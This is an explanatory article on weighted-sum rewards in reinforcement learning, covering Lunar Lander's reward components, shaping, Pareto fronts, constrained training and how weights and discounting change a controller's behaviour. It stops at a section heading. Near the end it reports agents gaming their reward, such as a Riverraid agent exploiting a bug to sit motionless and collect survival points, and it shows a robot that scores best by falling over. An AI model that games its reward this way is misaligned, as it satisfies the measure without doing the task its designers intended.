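# Weighted-sum rewards in learned controllers: how separate objectives shape behaviour and help explain it

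## Controllers trained on a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the controller to make its total reward over time as large as possible. Machine-learning papers mostly call the controller the "agent" and its surroundings the "environment". The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that control theorists call them the "controller" and the "plant", and use costs instead of rewards.

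The reward at each moment is a single number, but a designer may want several things at once. Somebody building a two-legged walking robot wants it to move forward without falling over, wasting effort or swinging its head about. The common solution is to write a separate reward for each aim, called a reward component, and add the components up. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) used eight standard simulated control tasks in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The software for all eight already computed the reward this way and passed only the total to the learning algorithm.

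A controller that has learned only from the total reward offers no way to tell which objective led to an action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues gave the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid the penalty for hitting an obstacle.

### The basic terms in one simulator

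Both of these papers use Lunar Lander, a small physics game that Oleg Klimov created. A rocket starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push, and the controller has to land it gently on a pad.

The **state** is the information the controller has at one moment. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, which documents the current version, lists eight numbers for the state: two coordinates, two velocities, the craft's angle, its turning speed, and two flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground. An **action** is something the controller can do in that state. The basic version has four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left side engine, fire the right side engine, or do nothing. A second version has continuous throttles. The controller chooses a new action fifty times per simulated second. The **policy**, written π, is the rule that chooses an action in each state. In the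 work described here, it is usually a neural network or a rule based on a network's output.

An episode is one attempt, from the first push until the lander comes to rest, crashes, leaves the screen or runs out of its 1,000 steps. The **return** is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1, which both papers set to 0.99. As a rule of thumb, a controller looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which here is 100 steps, or two simulated seconds of flight. A 100-point reward received 200 steps later adds only about 13 points to the current return.

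Finally, the **Q-function** gives the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following policy π. Unlike the immediate reward, it includes later rewards. Firing the main engine uses a little fuel, which slightly lowers the immediate reward, but if the lander is falling fast, the Q-function can still be far higher for firing than for doing nothing, because doing nothing leads to a crash.

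### The components of the Lunar Lander reward

The documentation describes the reward in words, and *lunar_lander.py*, the source file of an older release, has the exact formula. MacGlashan and colleagues split the reward into nine components.

| Component | Reward |
|---|---|
| Landing | +100 on the last step, if the lander has come to rest |
| Crash | −100 on the last step, if the body hits the ground or the lander leaves the screen |
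| Main engine | −0.3 for each step at full power |
| Side engines | −0.03 for each step at full power |
| Position | The change, since the previous step, in −100 × distance from the pad |
| Velocity | The change in −100 × speed |
| Angle | The change in −100 × tilt (in radians, ignoring direction) |
| Left leg | +10 on touching the ground, −10 on losing contact again |
| Right leg | The same for the other leg |

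Distance and speed are in the simulator's scaled units, and the lander starts about 1.41 units above the pad. A good landing therefore earns roughly 141 points for position, 20 for the legs and 100 for coming to rest. It loses about 30 for fuel, the figure given in a code comment for a simple hand-written controller. The total is about 230 points, plus whatever the lander earns for slowing down from its initial push. Gymnasium's threshold for a solution is 200 points.

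On the last step of a landing or a crash, the 100 points replace the other terms instead of being added to them. When the reward is split into components, they add up to the true total only if every other component is zero on that step.

In general, with m components, the composite reward is

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

where Rᵢ(s, a) is the expected reward from component i after action a in state s, and the **weight** wᵢ is the number that multiplies it. Where the weight stops and the component begins is partly a matter of bookkeeping. One can treat the 100 in the position term as a weight, or fold it into the component and set the weight to 1, as MacGlashan and colleagues do by default.

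A weighted sum has to be linear in its components, but each component Rᵢ can be any function of the state and action. Distance from the pad involves a square root, tilt involves an absolute value, and the crash penalty jumps from 0 to −100 when the body touches the ground. A designer can also write a single component for a penalty that applies only when the craft is both low and fast. The sum cannot include an interaction between components that the designer has already defined, such as a rule that fuel matters only once the expected number of crashes is below some limit.

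Researchers can also choose how finely to split the reward. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the game for research on multiple objectives, returns four numbers: one for landing or crashing, one for all the position, velocity, angle and leg terms together, and one for each type of engine. Juozapaitis and colleagues use eight components, one of which covers both legs.

All of these are divisions by type of reward, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as splitting the reward into types that people can understand. A controller's task can also be divided in other ways, and the overlapping vocabulary can cause confusion. One episode can be pictured as a table with a row for each component and a column for each time step. Decomposition by reward type adds up each row separately, while decomposition over time groups the columns, so that one total might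 cover the descent and another the last second before touchdown. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the task over time, often by splitting it into subtasks ("get above the pad", "slow down") and learning a policy for each. Juozapaitis and colleagues call their approach "orthogonal and complementary" to the temporal kind, and the two could be combined by keeping separate fuel and crash totals for each subtask.

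Decomposition over several agents involves more than one decision-maker, whereas decomposition by reward type involves a single controller with a single policy. If one controller ran the main engine and another ran the side engines, each might receive its own share of the reward. The algebra is similar enough in the two cases that Juozapaitis and colleagues took their learning rule from earlier work on multiple agents, replacing "agent" with "reward type".

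### Shaping rewards

Five of the nine components in the table (position, velocity, angle and the two legs) are **shaping rewards**, which a designer adds only to guide learning. A controller that starts out firing its engines almost at random will seldom come to rest intact and earn the 100 points for landing. The position term gives it feedback on every step.

The risk is that the controller learns to collect the guidance and neglects the task. An arbitrary added reward can change which policy is optimal, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) points out. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a score, and adds

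F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. The proof is short, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) has a compact version. When one adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a path of n steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the two ends, and the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, and in a task that never ends the other term shrinks to nothing (given γ below 1 and a bounded Φ). Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays as it was.

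*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but that no policy can raise its total return by going round the loop. It is therefore not quite right to say, as people sometimes do, that "a loop earns no shaping reward". *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that, in tasks that end, the potential has to be zero in every terminal state.

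Lunar Lander's shaping looks like this safe form but does not meet its conditions. The simulator adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ. Since

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′),

a controller with γ = 0.99 receives the safe form plus one per cent of the potential on every step. At the starting height that extra piece comes to about −1.4 points per step, more than four times the cost of running the main engine, so there is a standing pressure to get down quickly.

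The other problem is that the potential does not return to zero at the end of the episode, so the lander keeps the points for wherever it finished. The lander earns 100 points for coming to rest anywhere, on the pad or off it, and only the position term depends on where the pad is. A lander that settles at pad height but halfway to the edge of the screen loses about 50 points, and that loss is the only incentive to land on the pad. Changing the shaping to satisfy the theorem would remove this incentive. The position term therefore encodes part of the actual goal, although it is usually called shaping.

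### Why component values add up

The **component value** Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-function of a single component. It is the expected discounted sum of that component's rewards alone when the controller takes action a in state s and then follows its actual policy. For the main-engine component, it is a forecast of the penalties for using fuel. For the crash component, it combines the chance of a crash with how soon it would happen.

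For any fixed policy, the Q-function of the composite reward is the same weighted sum of these component values. MacGlashan and colleagues prove it by writing out the definition and rearranging:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes, starting from state s and action a. The second line swaps the order of the two sums and uses linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The components don't have to be independent, so the identity holds exactly even if, for example, saving fuel makes a lander more likely to crash.

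The identity holds only if every component value uses the same discount factor and, most importantly, the same policy. If one network learned the value of flying purely to save fuel and another the value of flying purely to avoid crashes, each would describe a different flight, and their sum would generally exceed what any single flight could achieve. The identity also applies only to true values. A neural network estimates these values, and its estimates can be wrong for some components and right for others.

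### Re-scoring a policy and retraining it

In the last line of the proof, the weights are outside the component values. Anyone who has a policy's component values can therefore calculate its value under different weights by multiplying and adding, with no further training. MacGlashan and colleagues point out this advantage, but they also note that the component values describe only the policy that produced them, so recalculating with new weights does not show what a controller trained on those weights would do.

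An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. It leaves out shaping rewards and discounting, and gives the lander only two policies. The careful policy brakes hard, lands 95 per cent of the time and uses 30 points of fuel. The fuel-saving policy lands 80 per cent of the time and uses 12. With +100 for a landing and −100 for a crash, the careful policy averages 90 points from landings and crashes, and the fuel-saving policy averages 60.

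| Policy | Outcome | Fuel | Total, fuel weight 1 | Total, fuel weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | −30 | 60 | 0 |
| Thrifty | 60 | −12 | 48 | 24 |

If training works, a fuel weight of 1 produces the careful policy. Suppose the designer wants to know what would happen if the fuel weight were tripled. Re-scoring the careful policy with the new weight gives 0, which is correct for that policy. But a controller trained with the new weight would switch to the thrifty policy, which scores 24 and crashes in one flight out of five instead of one out of twenty. The designer could not predict this change from the careful policy's component values alone.

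Re-scoring the old policy under the new weights gives a lower bound on the best possible weighted total, because the old policy is still available. Actual training may fall short of that best. The bound doesn't apply to individual components, and any of them can get worse, as the landing rate does here. Finding out which ones would get worse takes either new training or knowledge of what the other policies achieve. Even with a complete list of policies, a designer might not be able to reach each one by adjusting the weights. This applies even to Pareto-optimal policies, those for which no other policy does at least as well on every component and better on at least one.

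## Which policies a weighted sum can select

Whether a designer can reach a policy by adjusting the weights depends on where that policy lies among the alternatives. Each policy is a point on a graph, and its coordinates are its expected returns, one for each reward component. These coordinates form the policy's **value vector**. With two components, the points lie on a plane. The lander's nine components would need nine dimensions, but the reasoning is the same.

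### Four policies on a plane

Suppose a delivery vehicle has one component for speed and one for economy, and that only four policies are available. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Speed | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 8 |

If we compare any two of these four policies, each is better on one component and worse on the other. All four are therefore Pareto optimal, and their value vectors form the **Pareto front**.

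Turning a value vector into one number by a weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. Let speed have weight w, between 0 and 1, and economy the weight 1 − w. Making the weights add up to 1 loses nothing, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies as it was. The composite values are

A: 2 + 8w

B: 7

C: 10 − 8w

D: 8 − 3w

On the drawing, points with the same composite value lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The best policy is the last point the line touches as it slides up and to the right, which is the farthest point in the direction given by the weights.

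| Weight on speed | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.60 | 7 | 8.40 | 7.40 | C |
| 0.37 | 4.96 | 7 | 7.04 | 6.89 | C |
| 0.38 | 5.04 | 7 | 6.96 | 6.86 | B |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 7 | 6.00 | 6.50 | B |
| 0.62 | 6.96 | 7 | 5.04 | 6.14 | B |
| 0.63 | 7.04 | 7 | 4.96 | 6.11 | A |
| 0.80 | 8.40 | 7 | 3.60 | 5.60 | A |

A scores highest when w is above 0.625, B when w is between 0.375 and 0.625, and C when w is below 0.375. D never scores highest, because it beats B only when w is below one third and beats C only when w is above 0.4. D comes closest at w = 0.375, where it scores 6.875 and B and C both score 7. On the drawing, D lies slightly behind the straight line from B to C.

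The behaviour also changes in jumps. Moving w from 0.37 to 0.38 raises the speed score from 2 to 7 and cuts economy from 10 to 7, but moving it from 0.38 to 0.62 changes nothing. A designer who tried 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would conclude that the weight hardly matters, whereas trying 0.35 and 0.4 would suggest that the vehicle is extremely sensitive to it.

The best achievable composite value, V*(w), shows little sign of these jumps. It is the highest of the four straight lines at each w, so it falls from 10 to 7 as w goes from 0 to 0.375, stays at 7 until 0.625, and then climbs back to 10. It bends at each switch but never jumps. For any finite list of policies, V* is made of straight pieces and is convex (it never bends downwards). To see why it is convex, take two weightings and the one halfway between them. The best policy at the halfway point has a composite value there equal to the average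 of its values at the two ends, and at each end V* is at least as high as that policy's value. So V* at the halfway point cannot exceed the average of V* at the ends. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves both properties for problems with finitely many states and actions. With continuous throttles there can be infinitely many candidate policies, and V* is then still convex but can be smoothly curved.

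Raising one component's weight while holding the others fixed cannot lower the return on that component, provided that training finds the true optimum each time. This follows from the convexity of V*. The slope of V* with respect to that weight is the return that the best policy earns on the component, and the slope of a convex function never falls as the weight increases. The returns on the other components can rise or fall.

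### Mixing two policies

If the vehicle chooses at random before each trip, using B 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent, its average speed score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5 and its average economy score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2. D has the same speed score but an economy score of only 8, so it is no longer Pareto optimal once the designer allows random choices.

Mixing B and C in other proportions gives every other point on the line between them, and mixing A with B gives the points on the line between A and B. The set of achievable value vectors becomes convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the dent where D lay is gone.

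The vehicle doesn't have to make its random choice at the start of the trip. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that in problems with finitely many states and actions, policies that randomise afresh in each state, with odds that depend only on that state, can achieve everything that more complicated policies can. The proof uses the frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. The policy's return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so the value vector is a linear function of the frequencies. Mixing two policies mixes their frequencies, and a suitable choice of odds in each state reproduces the mixture.

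These odds are usually not 60 to 40 everywhere. If B passes through a junction three times as often as C, then in the mixture B accounts for 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units of visits there and C for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The combined policy should therefore take B's action at that junction about 82 per cent of the time.

If the achievable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. No policy reaches the region strictly above and to the right of a Pareto-optimal point, since it would beat the point on both components. This region and the achievable set are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line separates them, and its slope gives the weights. The achievable set here has flat sides and finitely many corners, and Grand-Clément shows that for such sets one can always choose weights that are all positive.

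The converse does not require convexity. If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest composite value must be Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher value. A weight of zero removes this guarantee. At w = 1, for example, a policy with scores of (10, 1) would tie with A, even though A dominates it.

This result conflicts with the common statement that weighted sums reach only the convex regions of the Pareto front. That statement, which appears in Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues' *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is correct for a list of deterministic policies such as A to D, but wrong once the controller may randomise. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that the achievable set is convex for policies that randomise state by state, and notes that the same conclusion follows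 from older work on constrained decision problems. It traces the common statement to a belief, more than a decade old, that the achievable set has an irregular shape.

The convexity result also requires every component to share the same discount factor and the same dynamics, that is, the same probabilities of moving from one state to another. Grand-Clément gives an example with two models of the environment in which the same action has different effects. The value vectors of policies that look only at the current state form a single curve, and these policies cannot reach the points on a straight line between two points of the curve. Allowing policies that remember what has happened so far restores convexity. A designer who scores one robot controller in two simulators with different friction, and treats the two scores as components, does not meet the shared-dynamics condition.

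### Why training tends to return the corners

The theorem guarantees that some weighting makes the point (5, 8.2) optimal, but not that the point is the only optimum. The required weight on speed, w, is exactly 0.375, at which B, C and every mixture of them score 7. The reward therefore gives a learning algorithm no basis for selecting the 60:40 mixture over the others. Only B is optimal at w = 0.376, and only C is optimal at w = 0.374.

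Lu and colleagues have a small decision problem in which the same thing happens with a very ordinary choice of weights. It has two states and two actions, and a discount factor of 0.5. Whatever the controller does, it stays in its current state with probability one half. In the first state the actions earn (1, 5) or (5, 1), and in the second they earn (10, 1) or (5, 2). Working out the four deterministic policies, starting from the first state, gives these value vectors:

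| Action in first state earns | Action in second state earns | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) |

The policy in the last row corresponds to D. None of the other three policies dominates it, but no weighting selects it, and a controller that randomises in the first state can reach (10, 4.5). With equal weights, the policies at (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) both total 14.5, as does every mixture of the two. A designer who added the two components could therefore get either policy or any mixture of them.

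Lu and colleagues attribute the narrow range of policies that weighted-sum methods find in practice to two causes. First, most reinforcement learning algorithms tend to find deterministic policies, because a problem with a single reward always has an optimal deterministic policy. Second, the weights that would select a mixture of policies can't be set precisely enough numerically, because the slightest error leaves a deterministic policy as the only optimum.

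Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness to every component's reward:

R̃ᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + α f(π(s))

Here π(s) lists the policy's action probabilities in state s, f is a strongly concave function of them, and α sets the size of the bonus. In the experiments, f is the entropy, which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus makes the flat sides of the achievable set curve outwards. Each weighting then has exactly one best value vector, which moves continuously as the weights change.

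The four delivery policies illustrate both the benefit and the drawback of this. If the vehicle chooses among them once per trip, with an entropy bonus and α = 0.5, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(V/α), where V is each policy's composite value. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.40 then moves the vehicle's average scores, not counting the bonus, from about (4.29, 8.56) to about (5.05, 8.07). With no bonus in the objective, the same change makes the scores jump from (2, 10) to (7, 7).

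The drawback is that at w = 0.40 the vehicle now uses D on 28 per cent of trips, and occasionally even A. A mixture of only B and C with the same speed would have an economy of 8.17, so the bonus has moved the vehicle slightly inside the front. A larger α smooths more and moves it further inside.

Lu and colleagues built an algorithm, CAPQL, on this idea and tested it on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid). They used the parts of each robot's usual reward as the components and ran every method with five random seeds. CAPQL earned higher returns than the earlier weighted-sum methods on all four robots and learned faster. On Hopper, increasing α made training steadier, but final performance dropped at the largest value, 0.8. They measured the average return under randomly drawn weightings. A controller can do well on that measure with corner policies alone, so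 the robot results are better evidence for steadier training than for a fuller range of trade-offs.

Another way to avoid the problem is to stop using a fixed weighted sum. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) start from an ideal point that is at least as good as any policy on every component. They multiply a policy's shortfall from that point on each component by a preference weight, then try to minimise the largest result. If the delivery vehicle's ideal point is (10, 10) and the preference weights are 2/7 for speed and 5/7 for economy, the largest weighted shortfall is about 1.43 for D, 2.14 for B, 2.29 for C and 5.71 for A, so this rule selects D. If the vehicle may mix policies, the optimum moves to (5.2, 8.08), which is on the flat stretch between B and C.

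Kubo and colleagues use a smoothed version of this rule and prove that each set of preferences then has a single best value vector. Their algorithm still trains on a weighted sum at each step, but it recalculates the weights from the current returns, so a component that has fallen behind gets more weight in the next update.

A gap in a set of trained policies can mean that training failed to find a policy the weights would have selected, rather than that geometry ruled it out. Ambadkar and colleagues kept linear weights but changed the training. Their learner processes each component separately before combining them, and an added term pushes the policy to behave differently under different weights. With these changes, they found broader fronts than earlier methods had.

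### Deterministic controllers and single episodes

The dent returns if the controller has to be deterministic. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where it would be hard to explain to practitioners why a decision was partly random. Engineers may also want a robot to behave the same way each time so that they can test it. The designer must then choose between A, B, C and D, and no weighted sum of speed and economy will select D.

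Randomising in each state also requires a policy network that can represent the mixture. Many controllers with continuous actions draw each action from a single bell curve. If one policy brakes hard in some state and the other coasts, a bell curve cannot put most of its probability on those two actions. It may centre on half-braking, which neither policy would do.

A user who cares about each trip rather than the average has a different reason to prefer D. Suppose each policy earns exactly its listed scores on every trip, and a customer accepts a trip only if speed is at least 4 and economy is at least 7.5. The customer accepts every trip under D. The mixture of B and C has a better average, (5, 8.2), but the customer rejects every trip because the B trips are too wasteful and the C trips are too slow.

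One can average the returns over many episodes and then apply the user's scoring rule, or score each episode and then average the scores. Both orders give the same result for a weighted sum, because expectation is linear, but they can rank policies differently under a threshold or any other nonlinear rule. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*, study the case in which the rule applies to each episode. They derive a form of the standard optimality equation that includes the time and the reward accumulated so far. A policy based only on a vehicle's position and speed isn't enough in this case, because a vehicle that has used most of its energy allowance may need to drive differently from one at the same place with plenty left.

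### Thresholds, priorities and fairness

A fixed weighted sum sets a constant exchange rate between objectives, and many requirements do not have this form. With w = 0.5, the designer accepts losing one point of economy for any gain of more than one point of speed, whatever the current scores are.

The simplest case is a threshold rule, such as "Keep economy at 8 or above, and otherwise be as fast as possible". This rule gives economy a very high weight below 8 and no weight above 8. Among the four deterministic policies, C and D meet the condition and D is faster, so the rule selects D, the policy that no weighting can select.

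A strict priority, also called a lexicographic ordering, ranks policies on one component and uses the next only to break ties. For example, a lander's designer might want the fewest possible crashes and use fuel consumption only to choose between equally safe policies. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that no single number can represent such an ordering. If crash rate and fuel use can both take any value in a range, each crash rate must have its own interval of numbers, separate from the others, to rank the fuel levels within it. This is impossible because there are uncountably many crash rates and the number line has room for only countably many separate intervals.

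In practice, the designer needs only the top-ranked policy. With a finite number of candidates, a large enough weight on the first component selects the same policy as strict priority would, but it is hard to know how large the weight must be. If one policy crashes one time fewer in 10,000 flights but uses 20 more points of fuel per flight, the crash penalty must exceed 200,000 points for the safer policy to score higher. A weight that large can mask the fuel signal during learning.

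Fairness raises two separate problems, one of which is how scores are spread across episodes. Suppose one policy gives every passenger a comfort score of 7, and another gives half of them 10 and the other half 4. The averages are equal, so a weighted sum of expected returns cannot distinguish between the two policies. If we take the square root of each passenger's score before averaging, the even policy scores higher, at 2.65 compared with 2.58.

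The other problem arises when each component stands for a different person or group. A designer may then want to maximise the lowest component, which is called the max-min criterion. For the delivery vehicle, the max-min policy is B, whose lower score is 7. This is also the lowest value that V*(w), the best composite value, reaches as the weights vary. The two values are always equal when the achievable set is convex. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses the convexity of V* to search for the weights that minimise it. Grand-Clément shows that a max-min solution can fail to be Pareto optimal, because the criterion does not distinguish between policies with the same minimum, such as those at (7, 7) and (7, 9). Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead use welfare functions, which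 account for both the level of the returns and how evenly they are spread.

### A constraint as a weight that moves during training

Designers who have a threshold in mind often use a constrained method. The usual way to build one is with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as the price of missing the threshold. For the rule "maximise speed, with average economy at least 8", the controller maximises

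speed + λ × (economy − 8)

For a fixed λ, the term −8λ is the same for every policy and has no effect on the ranking. What remains is speed + λ × economy, an ordinary weighted sum with weights 1 and λ. The method differs from a fixed sum because it adjusts λ as training proceeds:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (8 − economy))

The step size η controls how fast the weight on economy changes. The weight rises when economy is below 8 and falls when economy is above 8.

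In the example with four policies, suppose that λ starts at 0, that η = 0.2, and that after each change the controller trains until it finds the best deterministic policy.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Economy | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 2 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | B | 7 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | B | 7 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | B | 7 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | C | 10 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 1.4 | B | 7 | +0.2 |

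Rounds 3 to 5 then repeat forever. Over one cycle the controller uses B twice and C once, so its average economy is exactly 8 and its average speed is 5.33. This is the best any mixture can do under the constraint. The multiplier oscillates around 5/3, which corresponds to w = 1/(1 + 5/3) = 0.375, the weight at which B and C tie.

A constrained method finds the right weights without the engineer having to guess them, but each round can still only produce a policy that some weighted sum selects. If the engineer stops training and keeps the latest policy, it will be B, which breaks the constraint, or C, which is much slower than necessary. To get the promised average, the engineer has to keep both policies and alternate between them, or train a single policy that randomises. D meets the threshold exactly and loses only a third of a point of speed, but no round produces it.

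The link between multipliers and weights also runs in the other direction. To show that every corner or edge of the Pareto front is optimal for some set of positive weights, Grand-Clément takes a Pareto-optimal point and maximises the plain sum of all components, using the point's own returns as thresholds that no component may fall below. Only the point itself meets these thresholds. If λᵢ is the multiplier on component i's threshold, the point is optimal for the weighted sum that gives component i weight 1 + λᵢ.

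### The dispute over scalar reward

These limits are part of a wider argument about whether one number can adequately state a goal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, by which they mean a single number at each step. They hold that such a number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

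Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to fit the solutions together. AlphaZero learned to balance attack against defence and influence against territory without a separate reward for any of them. They take this as a reason to prefer one goal to many, since a single goal also determines how the abilities should combine. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover those cases too.

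Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. A method that handles lists therefore also handles single rewards, but the reverse is not true. They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation and acquiring knowledge. But they argue that when a task's aims conflict, a linear weighting limits which solutions a controller can find, and an agent that has seen only the total has no basis for adapting when priorities change. They also argue that maximising one simple quantity without restriction can be dangerous, and that a designer is unlikely to get the whole trade-off right in one attempt.

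Much of the disagreement about expressive power goes away once one distinguishes a single reward from a weighted sum of given components. Silver and colleagues note that a designer can in principle induce any behaviour by choosing a reward for that purpose, and this is true of D. Suppose the vehicle gets 1 point at the end of each trip if speed was at least 4 and economy at least 7.5, and 0 otherwise. D earns 1 point per trip and the other three policies earn nothing, so this single reward selects D, which no weighting of speed and economy can do. The controller needs to know its running totals, so the state has to include them. The objection from Vamplew and colleagues holds against the weighted sum, and against any single number where the designer wants a strict priority over a continuous range, but not against using a single reward to select D.

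Their practical objections still hold despite this distinction. The pass-or-fail reward selects D, but it doesn't show the vehicle how close a failed trip came to passing, and it becomes useless if a customer later changes the speed limit from 4 to 6. A vehicle that had recorded speed and economy separately could re-score the policies it already knew. Separate records also help after something has gone wrong. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a system with one objective can report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward, whereas one with several can show which trade-off it made and what a different trade-off would have led to. Designers can keep the weighted sum and still get much of this benefit by training the controller on the total while its software keeps a separate value for each component.

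## How weights change what a controller does

The delivery vehicle's speed and economy scores both ran from 2 to 10, so equal weights treated the two objectives roughly alike. Real controllers rarely have all their components on one scale. One component may measure distance in metres and another squared joint accelerations, and one may add reward at every step while another adds it once per episode. The weight is only one of several factors that determine how strongly a component affects behaviour, so its size alone doesn't show how important the objective is.

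### Units, frequency and variation

The reward for legged robots in *HORIZON* (2026) includes penalties with weights from −5.0, for errors in body height, to −0.00000025, for joint acceleration. The height penalty multiplies its weight by the squared error. If the units are metres, a body 5 cm too low lowers the reward by 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125 on that step. The penalty for moving the hips away from their resting angles has a weight of only −0.4, but it uses the deviation itself instead of its square. A hip deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) therefore lowers the reward by 0.04, more than three times as much.

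If both errors become four times as large, the order reverses, with a penalty of 0.2 for the height error and 0.16 for the hip error. The weight also depends on the units, so a designer who recorded height in centimetres would need a weight of −0.0005 to get the same penalty.

Frequency has an even larger effect. A reward of c on every step of an episode that never ends is worth

c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c / (1 − γ)

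which is 100c when the discount factor γ is 0.99. A one-off reward is worth at most its face value.

*Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a termination penalty of −10, one of the two largest weights in its reward table. But the two components for moving at the commanded speed together give up to 3 points per step, so the penalty equals little more than three steps of good walking. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stayed upright could earn up to 300 discounted points from those two components. The loss of this future reward is the main deterrent to falling, and the explicit penalty adds little.

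A component must also vary with the action to influence the controller's choice. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a component whose value is large but almost the same for every available action. Removing it would hardly change the choice.

### When it pays to fall over

Suppose a walking robot pays a penalty of 1 on every step, perhaps for energy, and a single penalty of 50 if it falls. A fall ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stays up forever collects −100. If it falls after k steps, its return is

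−(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) − 50γᵏ = −100 + 50γᵏ

This is highest at k = 0, where it equals −50. Falling after 100 steps gives about −82. The best policy is therefore to fall at once, even though the fall penalty is fifty times the step penalty.

A robot that loses c points per step scores higher by falling whenever the fall penalty is below c / (1 − γ). For c = 1, this threshold is 10 points at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Raising γ to make a controller more far-sighted can therefore make the fall penalty too small, even if no weight changes. A time limit lowers the threshold. If the episode in the example is limited to 68 steps, the robot loses less than 50 points by standing and should stay up.

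One remedy is to reward the robot for surviving. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a reward of 1.0 for every step on which the robot is still "alive". Adding a constant to every step matters only when the controller can end the episode, because otherwise it raises the return of all policies equally. In the example, an extra point per step cancels the energy penalty, so standing scores 0 and falling still scores −50.

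A survival reward creates the opposite problem in a task with a finish line. If a robot earns a net 1 point per step and 50 points for finishing, it scores more by walking about forever and collecting 100. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe a similar case in the Atari game Riverraid, where the player flies a plane along a river. They rewarded agents for staying alive and penalised them for shooting. Some exploited a bug that held the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game clock ran on.

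Designers can also stop an agent from ending the task early to avoid penalties. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained GT Sophy, an agent that races cars in a PlayStation game, in runs of up to 150 seconds. Their published approximate code never marks a step as the end of the task, so a car that hits a wall can still receive later penalties and has to get moving again to earn any reward.

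### Changing the control rate

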